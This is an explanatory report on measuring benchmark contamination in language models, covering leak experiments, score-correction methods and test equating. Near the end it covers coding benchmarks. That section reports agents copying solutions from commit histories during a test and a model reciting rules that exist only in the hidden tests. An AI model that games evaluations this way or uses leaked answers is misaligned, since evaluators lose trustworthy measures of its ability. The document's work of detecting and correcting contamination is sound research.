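| Other problems, original wording | 49.0% | 40.0% | −9.0 |
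| Other problems, paraphrases | 51.5% | 42.5% | −9.0 |

The effect of the leak is the change in score on leaked problems minus the change on the others. It is 15 − (−9) = 24 points for the original wording and 17.5 points for the paraphrases. An evaluator who only compares the contaminated model's scores on the two wordings can detect at most the 6.5-point difference between these effects.

Opoku and Banahene trained each model four times with different random seeds. The table gives the average effects in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the effect carried over to paraphrases.

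| Model | Effect on leaked wording | Effect on paraphrases | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 32% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 78% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | 118% |
| Average of the four | 25.2 | 19.2 | 76% |

An evaluator who compares scores on the leaked wording with scores on paraphrases would therefore miss about three quarters of the gain. The 95% interval is wide, from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the leak raised scores more on the paraphrases than on the wording the model had trained on, as it did for StableLM. StableLM gained 18 points from the leak, but the comparison would make it look slightly worse on the leaked wording than on the paraphrases.

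The results differ widely between models. OLMo contributes the most to the average, but it lost 34 points on the control problems in its first run, so much of its "gain" comes from leaked problems that it could still solve. Leaving OLMo out barely changes the average share, which becomes 74%. Extra training runs didn't narrow the interval because they all used the same 200 problems. Since the interval's lower end is just under one half, Opoku and Banahene say that a "substantial share" of the effect carries over, rather than "most".

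In the ITD experiment, which used a larger model, part of the gain from contamination also remained after rewriting. The share was smaller (about 47% on GSM8K), perhaps because ITD changes a problem's whole story.

### Reworded questions with familiar options

Opoku and Banahene repeated the experiment on ARC with one model, StableLM. They measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable option as its answer. The prompt didn't list the options.

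The first attempt to contaminate a model lowered its accuracy on the leaked questions from 46% to 28%. The leaked training examples ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A.", and the model learned to favor the first option, which it picked for 68% of the leaked questions. Its training loss had still fallen as expected. Whether a leak inflates a score therefore depends on whether the leaked text has a form that the scoring method can reward.

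In the second attempt, each training example was the question followed by the text of the correct option. The researchers had promised in advance to stop after the first ARC study, and they disclose that they did not. The table shows accuracy before and after training in a later run with the same leak and a fuller set of control questions.

| Version of the ARC questions | Leaked questions | Other questions | Effect of the leak |
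|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 46% → 100% | 40% → 45% | 49 points |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 42% → 98% | 40% → 45% | 51 points |
| Question and options reworded | 38% → 60% | 41% → 40% | 24 points |

Rewording only the question left the whole gain in place, because the memorized answer still appeared word for word among the options. Rewording the options too removed about half of the gain. The effect on the fully reworded questions was slightly smaller in three more training runs, and it averaged about 20 points over all four runs.

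As a check, Opoku and Banahene also ran the same training without any leaked questions, and no version of the test showed an effect of more than 2 points. No person has read the fully reworded questions, which a language model wrote and screened, so some may be faulty. Faulty rewrites would distort the result only if they were more common among the leaked questions than among the others.

### Leaks early and late in training

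All these leaks come at the end of training, in a small set of examples that the model sees several times. Real leaks often happen during pretraining, where a few copies of an item are scattered among billions of other documents. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens, into which they inserted test items from several benchmarks up to 256 times each.

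On some benchmarks, a single leaked copy of an item raised accuracy on that item, but the gain depended on the form of the copy. The researchers inserted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested items in the other format, the models did worse than on items they had never seen. Another pair of models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions and then failed to answer the originals. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test items in pretraining leads only to memorization.

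This seems to contradict the fine-tuning experiments, but the same models did generalize from differently worded biographies of invented people, supplying personal details in response to new prompts. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied wordings was better at supplying details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. Models may learn a fact from varied wordings but mostly memorize the text when they see repeated copies of one test question. That doesn't explain the failure on MMLU, where the models also saw varied wordings.

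When Wei and colleagues inserted the items only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end, while it memorized items inserted in the last quarter most strongly. The fine-tuning experiments therefore probably represent a late leak, such as test questions in an instruction dataset, better than a leak from an old web page in the pretraining data.

The effect of model size is hard to predict. The larger Hubble models memorized items from fewer copies, and training on more text weakened memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes memorizing test items from using them to raise a score. That work found that models used the items more when they were larger or had seen more repetitions. But a strong model may have little left to gain on an easy benchmark. Nobody has published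 a deliberate contamination experiment on a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Contamination or learning?

A model that can answer a leaked question in any wording has arguably learned something. If it read an ARC question about photosynthesis and can now say which gas plants take in, however someone phrases the question and the options, it knows the fact. People also learn from old exam papers, and they aren't expected to forget what they learned. On this view, an evaluator who tries to remove everything the model got from the leak is removing real knowledge.

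The argument for calling it contamination is that a GSM8K score is meant to estimate a model's school arithmetic in general. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 61% on the leaked GSM8K problems and 40% on the others, although it had done slightly better on the others before. Taking 61% as an estimate of its school arithmetic would badly overrate it. The gains that Opoku and Banahene report measure improvement on leaked problems beyond any change on similar ones. The model did learn the hundred leaked problems, in more than one wording, but they were no longer a fair sample of the rest.

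This argument is harder to make when the gain also appears on items that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, using either exact copies or new versions of the items, and tested it on both halves.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy before | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
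| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mostly raised scores on those same problems, as memorization would. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores almost equally on both halves, which fits the HumanEval gain described earlier and looks more like learning.

On MuSR's murder mysteries, even training on exact copies of one half of the questions raised scores about equally on both halves. Opoku and Banahene's method, with the other half as the control, would have found an effect of 0.6 points and missed a gain of more than 20. Olmo may have learned a sound way to work through such mysteries, since its training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Or it may have learned quirks of how MuSR's makers construct their stories. The control benchmark can't show which, because Olmo scored close to chance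 on it from the start.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection to their project that developers may reasonably want to cover every common task in training. A model trained on everything people ask of it is useful, even if it generalizes poorly to other tasks. They accept this, but reply that developers should then say openly that their test items no longer differ in kind from the training data. They also doubt that even perfect coverage would be equivalent to handling new kinds of problems. They recommend reporting each score alongside the score on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model does well above chance. If training raises only the first score, the model has probably learned the benchmark rather than the subject.

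## Comparing scores from the original and the cleaned benchmark

Someone evaluating a commercial model may have only two scores, perhaps 85% on the original benchmark and 72% on the cleaned one, with no uncontaminated copy of the model for comparison. To find out how much of the 13-point drop is due to contamination, the evaluator has to estimate how far an uncontaminated model's score would have dropped.

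### Three claims about comparability

Someone who says that scores on two versions of a benchmark are comparable could mean any of three things about clean models:

1. Equal averages: each model gets the same score on both versions.
2. Equal rankings: the models come in the same order on both versions.
3. Equal results item by item: each model gets the same items right on both versions.

The third claim implies the other two, and the first implies the second if it holds for every model. The reverse is not true. Three models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original and 50%, 61% and 73% on the cleaned version keep their order, but the best model's 73% on the cleaned version would look worse than an older model's 75% on the original. An unchanged average across models doesn't even guarantee that they keep their order. If the three models scored 72%, 70% and 68% on the cleaned version, their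 average would still be 70%, but their order would be reversed.

Someone choosing between two current models can run both on the cleaned version and ignore the old scores. But comparing a new model with one from 2023 that nobody can run any more requires the original and cleaned versions to give equal average scores, or at least a way to convert one score into the other.

Any comparison also has to allow for chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model gets 180 right only in the original version and 50 right only in the cleaned version. Its score drops by 13 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √((0.18 + 0.05 − 0.13²) / 1,000), or 2.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of 3.6 points.

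Failing to find a significant drop does not show the averages are equal. If a model scores 80% on the original benchmark and 79% on the cleaned one, with a margin of error of 3 points on the difference, the cleaned score could be anywhere from 4 points lower to 2 points higher than the original. An evaluator who wants to claim equality should decide beforehand what difference is acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies within it. If 23% of the item results change between versions, as in this example, reducing the margin to 1 point takes nearly 9,000 items.

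### Why a zero gap can hide errors on every item

Suppose a clean model has a 50% chance of solving each item in a benchmark. After cleaning, a contaminated copy of the model has a 70% chance on half of the items, where the inflation remains, and a 30% chance on the other half, where the cleaning went too far. Its average is 50%, the same as the clean model's, but its chance on every item is off by 20 points. Hou and colleagues make this argument in general form. If the chance of success is too high by d on half of the items and too low by d on the other half, the average gap is zero but the average absolute error per item is d.

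They developed their own measure for methods that suppress memorized responses, but it also works for cleaned benchmarks. It compares solve probabilities, and for an item q, the error is

Δ(q) = contaminated model's solve probability after the correction − clean model's solve probability on the original

The measure uses the absolute value |Δ(q)| so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel. It averages the errors within bands of items that the clean model is about equally likely to solve, then averages across the bands. This keeps the many items a weak model always fails from dominating the result. But a band with only a few items counts as much as one with hundreds, so a few noisy estimates can shift the result.

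Sampling noise also keeps the measure above zero. With 50 responses per item, two estimates for the same model would differ by about 8 points on average on items it solves half the time. An evaluator should measure the clean model twice and use the difference as the baseline. The measure requires a clean copy of the model, so it can test a cleaning method only in an experiment.

### Correcting the drop with reference models

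An evaluator can compare a commercial model's drop in score with how much other models' scores drop. Suppose several reference models that the evaluator believes are uncontaminated average 70% on the original benchmark and 66% on the cleaned version, while the commercial model falls from 85% to 72%. The reference models lost 4 points on average, so 9 of the commercial model's 13 lost points remain unexplained.

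This calculation assumes that cleaning costs every clean model the same number of points. Here are five invented reference models with the same averages:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Cleaned | 50% | 59% | 67% | 72% | 82% | 66% |
| Drop | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

This pattern of drops could arise if the rewriting mostly made hard items harder, because the weaker models already failed those items. Model D also scored 72% on the cleaned version, down 8 points from 80% on the original. By this comparison, the tested model should have lost 8 points too, so only 5 points of its drop remain unexplained.

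*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a statistical test that uses reference models to estimate how much a model's score on the original benchmark is inflated. The test finds the model's percentile among the reference models on a second benchmark, then takes the score at that percentile on the original as the expected score. The estimated inflation is the model's actual score on the original minus this expected score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scored 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

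With only a few reference models, the percentiles would jump in steps, so the method fits a smooth curve. It adds a random-guessing model to extend the curve at the low end. It estimates uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of both the models and the items.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on copies of Llama 2 and Phi-2 that they had contaminated themselves. With reworded items as the second benchmark, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. With newly generated items, it detected 98% of the contaminated models, compared with 71%. Most of the earlier methods had an advantage in this test, because the researchers set their detection thresholds using items known not to have leaked, which an evaluator usually can't do.

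The kinds of inflation the method can find depend on the second benchmark. Reworded items show only whether a model relies on the original wording. New items of the same kind also show whether it memorized the problems, and a different benchmark for the same skill also shows whether it specialized in the original's style.

### When the reference models are contaminated

Dekoninck and colleagues cannot guarantee that their 20 reference models are clean, and these include Phi and Mistral models, the two families with the most consistent drops on GSM1k. They argue that contaminated reference models only make the test more conservative, so it is less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated. They also propose testing each reference model against the others and removing suspicious ones.

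A cautious correction is useful in a test for contamination, but the corrected score can still be inaccurate. Suppose that 3 of the reference models' 70 points were inflation, which the cleaning removed, and that the new wording lowered their scores by only 1 point. The tested model would then have scored about 73% on the original without the leak, so 12 of its 13 lost points were inflation. The simple correction would give it 76%, which still includes 3 points of inflation. The same correction would put a clean model that lost only 1 point above its original score, as though that score had been too low.

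Testing the reference models against each other can expose one that differs from the rest, but not a leak that helped them all about equally. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as scoring higher on the original benchmark than other models' results would predict, so by their definition no model is contaminated if the benchmark leaked equally to all of them. That may be acceptable for ranking models on a leaderboard, but not for estimating how many arithmetic problems a model can solve.

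### Correcting the drop with unpublished items

Another approach keeps the model the same and changes the questions. Opoku and Banahene's CleanScore audit compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on two new wordings of each. Their control set consists of new, unpublished questions, each also reworded twice. The model cannot have memorised these questions, so any difference in accuracy between the first versions and the rewordings is a form gap.

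The published gap is the sum of two parts:

published gap = advantage from exposure + form gap on the benchmark

Nobody can observe the form gap on the benchmark, so the method assumes it is within some distance ρ of the form gap on the control set. If the interval for the published gap is [L, U] and the interval for the control gap is [l, u], then the interval for the advantage is [L − u − ρ, U − l + ρ].

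Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on the published wording, with an interval of 5 to 15, and 1 point higher on the first versions of the control questions, with an interval of −9 to 11. With ρ set at 2 points, the advantage from exposure could be between −8 points (5 − 11 − 2) and 26 points (15 + 9 + 2). Because this range includes zero, the evaluator can't say that exposure caused the published gap, even though the gap itself is clearly above zero.

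The result also depends on ρ, which the evaluator has to choose. In a simulation, Opoku and Banahene made the form gap on the benchmark 5 points larger than on the control set. The interval contained the true advantage 44.5% of the time when they set ρ to zero, 93.1% of the time at 2.5 points, and nearly always at 5 points. They recommend reporting results for a range of ρ values.

The audit tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC, with control sets of 60 arithmetic questions and 40 science questions. The plan, set in advance, was to report an advantage only if the intervals for both the published gap and the advantage after the correction excluded zero. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met this condition.

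This rule would have missed most substantial leaks. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits with a planted advantage of 10 points and counted how often the rule detected it:

| Published questions | Control questions | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None (published gap only) | 96% | 100% |
| 200 | 60 for GSM8K, 40 for ARC | 5% | 11% |
| 200 | 200 | 13% | 36% |
| 800 | 200 | 58% | 87% |

The first row shows how easy it is to detect a gap, but such a gap could come from the rewording alone. Ruling this out removes most of the statistical power because the control gap is so uncertain, but it also means false positives are rare. When no advantage was planted, the rule reported an advantage in at most 0.4% of the simulated audits.

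Ignoring the uncertainty in the control gap would have produced a positive finding for SmolLM2-1.7B on ARC. On the 40 control questions, that model scored 8.8 points lower on the first versions than on the rewordings. Treating that gap as exact would imply an advantage of 5 to 15 points on the published questions. A form gap also depends on the scoring method, not only the wording. When the researchers scored the same model by the answer letter it wrote, instead of the probabilities it gave to the options, it scored 8.8 points higher on the first versions.

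Even with a perfect control set, the corrected gap would leave out the part of a leak's effect that survives rewording, which was about three quarters in Opoku and Banahene's own experiment. A corrected gap of zero therefore does not prove that the original score was unaffected by a leak.

### When the ranking changes

According to Opoku and Banahene, *Contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders large language model leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reanalyses ConStat's results for 47 public models and 74 deliberately fine-tuned copies of Llama 2. It compares accuracy on original and paraphrased items. On HellaSwag, clean base models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so an evaluator who attributed that gap to contamination would wrongly conclude that these models were heavily contaminated.

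Xiao and Cheng therefore took each trained model's gap, its score on the original test minus its score on the paraphrased test, and subtracted the gap of a clean base model. The corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the original test set and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's official training portion. For models trained on the paraphrased test, it was −9.1 points, because that training raised scores more on the paraphrases than on the originals.

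Paraphrasing can lower scores substantially without changing the ranking. If every model loses 21 points, the averages are no longer comparable, but the order is the same. The finding that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards is therefore reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is better. However, comparing original and paraphrased scores can only reveal reordering caused by the part of the inflation that rewording removes. If contamination raised one model's score by 15 points regardless of wording, that model would keep its undeserved rank on both versions.

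Cleaning a benchmark can also change the ranking of models that have never seen its items. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 50%. On a benchmark with 70% easy items, A leads by 78.5% to 78%. If cleaning leaves equal numbers of easy and hard items, B leads by 70% to 67.5%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how much a change in the mix of item difficulties can affect the score difference between two models. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and define W as the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into another. If the difference between the two models' accuracy changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the change of mix can shift their score difference by at most L × W. With W = 0.05 and L = 0.6, that is 3 percentage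 points, so two models more than 3 points apart on the original benchmark could not swap places.

With an estimate of L, an evaluator can use the rule to identify which places in a ranking would stay the same if the mix of item difficulties changed. The rule assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on how hard an item is, so it doesn't cover memorization or rewordings that are harder for some models than for others.

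### Test equating

Examiners had to compare different versions of a test long before language models existed. During the First World War, the US Army used several versions of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating. Its makers assigned questions to the versions at random, checked that the versions were about equally difficult, and treated scores on those that passed as interchangeable. Later testing programs developed methods, known as equating, for adjusting scores when versions differ. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes equating as the strictest form of score conversion, after which people can use a score from either version for any purpose as if it came from the other.

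Two common methods give different answers for the five reference models. Linear equating matches the mean and the spread of the scores:

original score = 70 + (cleaned score − 66) × (14.1 / 10.9)

Here 14.1 and 10.9 are the standard deviations of the reference models' scores on the original and cleaned versions. The tested model's 72% on the cleaned version converts to about 78% on the original, which leaves 7 points of its 85% unexplained. Equipercentile equating, which matches percentiles as ConStat does, gives 80% and leaves 5 points. Subtracting the average drop left 9 points, although all three calculations use the same ten scores.

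Moses lists six requirements for a conversion to count as equating. They are ideals that real tests never meet perfectly, and a cleaned benchmark can fail each of them:

| Requirement | How a cleaned benchmark can fail it |
|---|---|
| Both versions measure the same thing | A regenerated question needs a different solution method |
| The conditions are the same | The prompt, response limit or scoring method has changed |
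| Both versions are equally and highly reliable | A clean subset has very few items left |
| At any given ability, it doesn't matter which version someone takes | A contaminated model does better on the original |
| The conversion is the same for every group | Reference models from one family lose more than those from another |
| Converting a score there and back gives the same score | The evaluator uses an ordinary regression, which predicts different values in each direction |

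Differences in evaluation settings are easy to overlook. When Opoku and Banahene raised the limit on response length from 320 to 768 tokens and accepted another common answer format, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same GSM8K questions rose from 71% to 93%. If an old score came from a run with a tight limit, comparing it with a new one could introduce an error larger than most estimates of contamination's effect.

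Successful equating shows only that total scores are interchangeable. Moses explains that equating adjusts for a difference in difficulty between versions, but not for particular test-takers doing unusually well or badly on particular items. An evaluator who wants to check that results match item by item still needs a measure like the one from Hou and colleagues or the fidelity measure from Sun and colleagues.

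### Anchor items and item response theory

The simplest way to equate two versions of a benchmark is to run the same models on both. This is easier than testing people twice, because a model doesn't get tired or remember the first version when it takes the second, unless someone trains it in between. But if a company has withdrawn a model, it can't be run on the cleaned version, and only its published results on the original remain.

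Examiners face this problem every year, because different students take each year's exam. In *The Impact of Anchor Item Exposure on Mean/Sigma Linking*, Barri describes the usual solution, which is to put the same set of questions, called anchor items, in both versions. The results on these questions show how much the two groups of students differ in ability.

The anchors for a cleaned benchmark could be items that the cleaning left unchanged. Suppose a group of old models averaged 70% on the original and 65% on the anchors, while a group of current models averages 75% on the cleaned version and 75% on the anchors. The current models are 10 points better on the anchors, so they would probably average about 80% on the original. They averaged only 75% on the cleaned version, so that version seems to be about 5 points harder, and the evaluator adds 5 points to its scores to make them comparable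 with scores on the original.

Item response theory makes such comparisons by modelling the chance that a test-taker answers each item correctly. In the simplest model, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If rewriting raises an item's difficulty by 0.4, the chance falls from 50% to 40%, but only from 95% to 93% or from 5% to 3%. An edit that makes every item harder by the same amount therefore lowers a mid-ability model's score by many more points than a very strong or very weak model's.

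*Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching module, notes that current IRT methods for linking and equating require the test to measure something close to a single ability. Contamination breaks this condition because memorization raises a model's chance of answering some items correctly but not others.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of an AI benchmark in different languages. For each language, it used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, then tested whether each of the other items had become easier or harder than in English, relative to the anchors. The same method could find individual faulty rewrites in a cleaned benchmark. It couldn't detect a change that affects all items equally, because an equal rise in difficulty has the same effect on scores as a fall in the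 models' ability.

### What happens when the anchors leak

Anchors only work if they are equally hard for both groups. Suppose that 4 of the current models' 10 extra points on the anchors came from memorization. The current models are then only 6 points better than the old ones and would average about 76% on the original without a leak. That makes the cleaned version only about 1 point harder, but the evaluator still adds 5 points. Every current model's adjusted score is therefore about 4 points too high, including any uncontaminated model's.

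Jurich (2011), in *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating*, simulated this for tests taken by people. Each of two test versions had 100 questions, including 20 anchors, and 3,000 simulated people took each version. Depending on the run, 10% or 50% of those taking the new version had already seen a quarter or all of the anchors, which raised their chance of answering a leaked question correctly by 50 percentage points. The cheating inflated the scores of everyone who took the new version, and none of five common methods for putting the two versions on the same scale adequately prevented this. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, report the same effect and call for research on finding and removing leaked questions.

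Examiners routinely check whether anchor items have become easier or harder over time, and often drop those that have. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items*, points out that the remaining anchors may then no longer resemble the whole test. For a leaked benchmark, the safest anchors are items that have never been public, but old models have no results on those unless the benchmark's makers withheld some from the start.

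### When the test-takers are a few dozen related models

Large testing programs can base a score conversion on thousands of people, but ConStat used only 20 reference models, and Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of most of their items from 12 models. They sampled up to 32 responses per item from each model, and leaving out one model at a time did not change their estimates much. But sampling more responses only measures those 12 models more precisely and doesn't show how another model would do.

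Educational researchers have tried to equate test versions taken by very small groups, for example by borrowing information from other tests. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) summarizes a study by Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011) in which one new version was much harder than the version it was supposed to match, and the borrowed information made the equating less accurate. An evaluator who assumes that a new cleaned benchmark behaves like earlier ones could also end up with a less accurate comparison.

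Models are also less independent than students, because many share training data or descend from the same base model. Ten Llama variants may provide little more information than two or three. On MMLU, a substantial share of items were noticeably easier or harder for some model families than for others of similar ability, so a conversion based on Llama models may be wrong for a Mistral model. An evaluator can check this by calculating the conversion separately for each family, but with only a few models in each, only large differences would stand out.

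Comparison is also difficult for the newest models, which often score higher than every reference model. In the invented example, the best reference model scores 82% on the cleaned version, so the table doesn't show how a clean model scoring 90% on that version would have done on the original. ConStat's random guesser extends the curve only downward. The problem is worse on old benchmarks such as GSM8K, where the best models all score close to the maximum.

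Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that an equating error on a human exam affects every test-taker. If an evaluator converts a whole leaderboard with the same faulty formula, the ranking may stay the same while every score is wrong. With so few models as test-takers, equating is better suited to estimating a range of plausible original scores than a single corrected score.

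### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly private mathematics problems, because some of the problems contained errors, not because they had leaked. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released version 2 in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

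A repair like this should change the scores of clean models, because the old scores were wrong. Suppose a model can solve 60% of all the problems, but the answer key rejects its correct answers to the faulty 42%. It would score about 35% on version 1 and 60% on version 2. A weaker model that can solve 50% would go from 29% to 50%. Both scores rise and the order stays the same, as expected when errors affect all models alike. The real effect may be smaller, since some errors may not cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

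Epoch AI gave the corrected set a new version number and kept version 1 available. Readers can tell which version a score comes from, and anyone with access to both can run a model on each. A benchmark cleaned of contamination needs the same labelling, because its scores may not be comparable with the original's even if its makers hope they are.

### What a report of a cleaned score should state

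The report should name the exact version of the benchmark and say how many items the evaluator kept, changed and removed. It should give the model's score on both versions, with the same prompt, response limit and scoring method, and the margin of error for the paired difference. It should also say whether the evaluator claims that averages, rankings or item-by-item results are equal, because each claim needs different evidence.

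An evaluator who corrects for difficulty should state which reference models or control items the correction uses and why the evaluator thinks they are clean. The report should also give each reference model's scores on both versions, so that others can try a different conversion. Opoku and Banahene recommend making the control set at least as large as the set of audited items and stating how often the audit would detect a leak of a given size. Without that detection rate, readers can't tell whether an audit that found no contamination would miss a ten-point advantage 95% of the time.

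For the model in the running example, the report could say: "The model scored 85% on the original and 72% on the cleaned version, a drop of 13 points (±2.9) on 1,000 items. Five reference models fell from 70% to 66% on average. Depending on the conversion, 72% on the cleaned version corresponds to 76–80% on the original, so we estimate the inflation at 5 to 9 points. This range does not include the uncertainty from using only five reference models, and the inflation would be larger if their original scores were inflated too."

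## Coding benchmarks: modified tasks, repair and retirement

An item in a modern coding benchmark is a whole software project with something broken or missing, so cleaning it involves changing more than the wording of a question.

### What a coding item contains

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what goes into each item:

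- the repository, which is the project's code as it stood just before a certain fix
- the issue, in which someone describes the fault or asks for a change
- hidden tests, some of which fail until the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works
- the reference fix, which is the change that the project's own programmers made

The model sees the repository and the issue and has to write a change to the code. It solves the item if all the hidden tests pass, even if its change looks nothing like the reference fix.

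One item comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django mistakenly accepts usernames ending in a line break because it checks them against a pattern that ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The reference fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

The issue for this item is public on GitHub, and later copies of Django's public code contain the fix and its tests. A developer could therefore delete every copy of the SWE-bench file from the training data and still train a model on the answer.

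Rewording the issue therefore does little to stop a model from using a memorized fix. Even if the issue is reworded to describe how people can register names that end in an invisible newline, the model still has to change the same characters in the same file, and the surrounding code is still recognizable as Django. A model that has memorized the current version of Django can write `\Z` however the issue is phrased. To make that memory useless, an evaluator has to change what the software should do or the code the model starts from, then update the tests and the reference fix to match.

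A solution can also leak during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. A model could do this even if its training data were clean. The remedy is to block access to commits made after the task's starting point, and the task itself doesn't need to be rewritten.

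### MaxxBench: familiar tasks with small changes

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, avoids old fixes. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. The solutions never went into the projects, so later copies of the code don't contain them. But anyone can download the task files from Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, so the tasks may have leaked into training data since their release.

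In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. One kind of change is to require lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo found that such changes sharply lowered the scores of many coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

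| Model | 89 original tasks | Modified versions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. With that many attempts, luck could plausibly explain a difference of at most about 8 points, so the modified tasks were harder for both models. There are at least three possible reasons.

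The models may have memorized the original tasks. A model that recalls the old solution may submit it even though the requirements have changed.

The developers may instead have trained the models on many similar tasks, but not on the DeepSWE tasks themselves. The replication study calls this "benchmaxxing" and describes the drops as consistent with it. But practice on similar tasks should help with both the original DeepSWE tasks and the versions with different filenames. Such training would explain the drops only if it had taught the models rigid habits, such as always naming files in the usual way.

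The modified tasks may also be harder. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail, and an unusual one may conflict with the project's conventions. DeepSeek's score on the modified tasks is 82% of its original score, and Kimi's is 81%. Difficulty alone would explain both results if the change caused an uncontaminated model to fail in about 18% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The similar ratios fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the two models had memorized about the same amount.

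Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. One would test a clean model, such as one trained before DeepSWE came out, on both versions. The other would give the tested model new, unpublished tasks that match the originals in style and difficulty.

| Explanation | Clean model, modified tasks | Tested model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the original tasks | Same score | Lower score |
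| Specialization in such tasks | Same score | Same score |
| Modified tasks are harder | Lower score | Same score |

The replication included neither experiment. Evaluators can also read the failed solutions to see whether they do what the original task asked. A match suggests memorization only if the original requirement was arbitrary. For example, a model that had never seen the task might well use capital letters in a filename because every other file in the project has them.

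Other studies disturb coding tasks without changing what the agent should build. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), simulated users edit the code while the agent is working. Three such edits lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 4.9 points on 25 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 3.4 points on 25 DeepSWE tasks. Interruptions can thus lower scores by a few points, but these edits differ too much from those in MaxxBench to serve as its control.

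*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the starting code of 111 tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The agent starts from work that another agent submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. It gets the original request and no warning that anything is wrong. This tests whether an agent can recover from another agent's mistakes, but it would not remove the effect of a leak, because a model that has memorized a working solution to the original request can discard the flawed code and write that solution.

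### Models that know the hidden tests

More specific evidence of memory comes from Terminal-Bench. In a November 2026 report for R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro treated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this experiment too, with one attempt per task. A language model judged whether the agent mentioned a hidden rule that appeared in neither the task nor the output of its tools.

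| Tasks on which the model mentioned a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| While listing its instructions at the researchers' request | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

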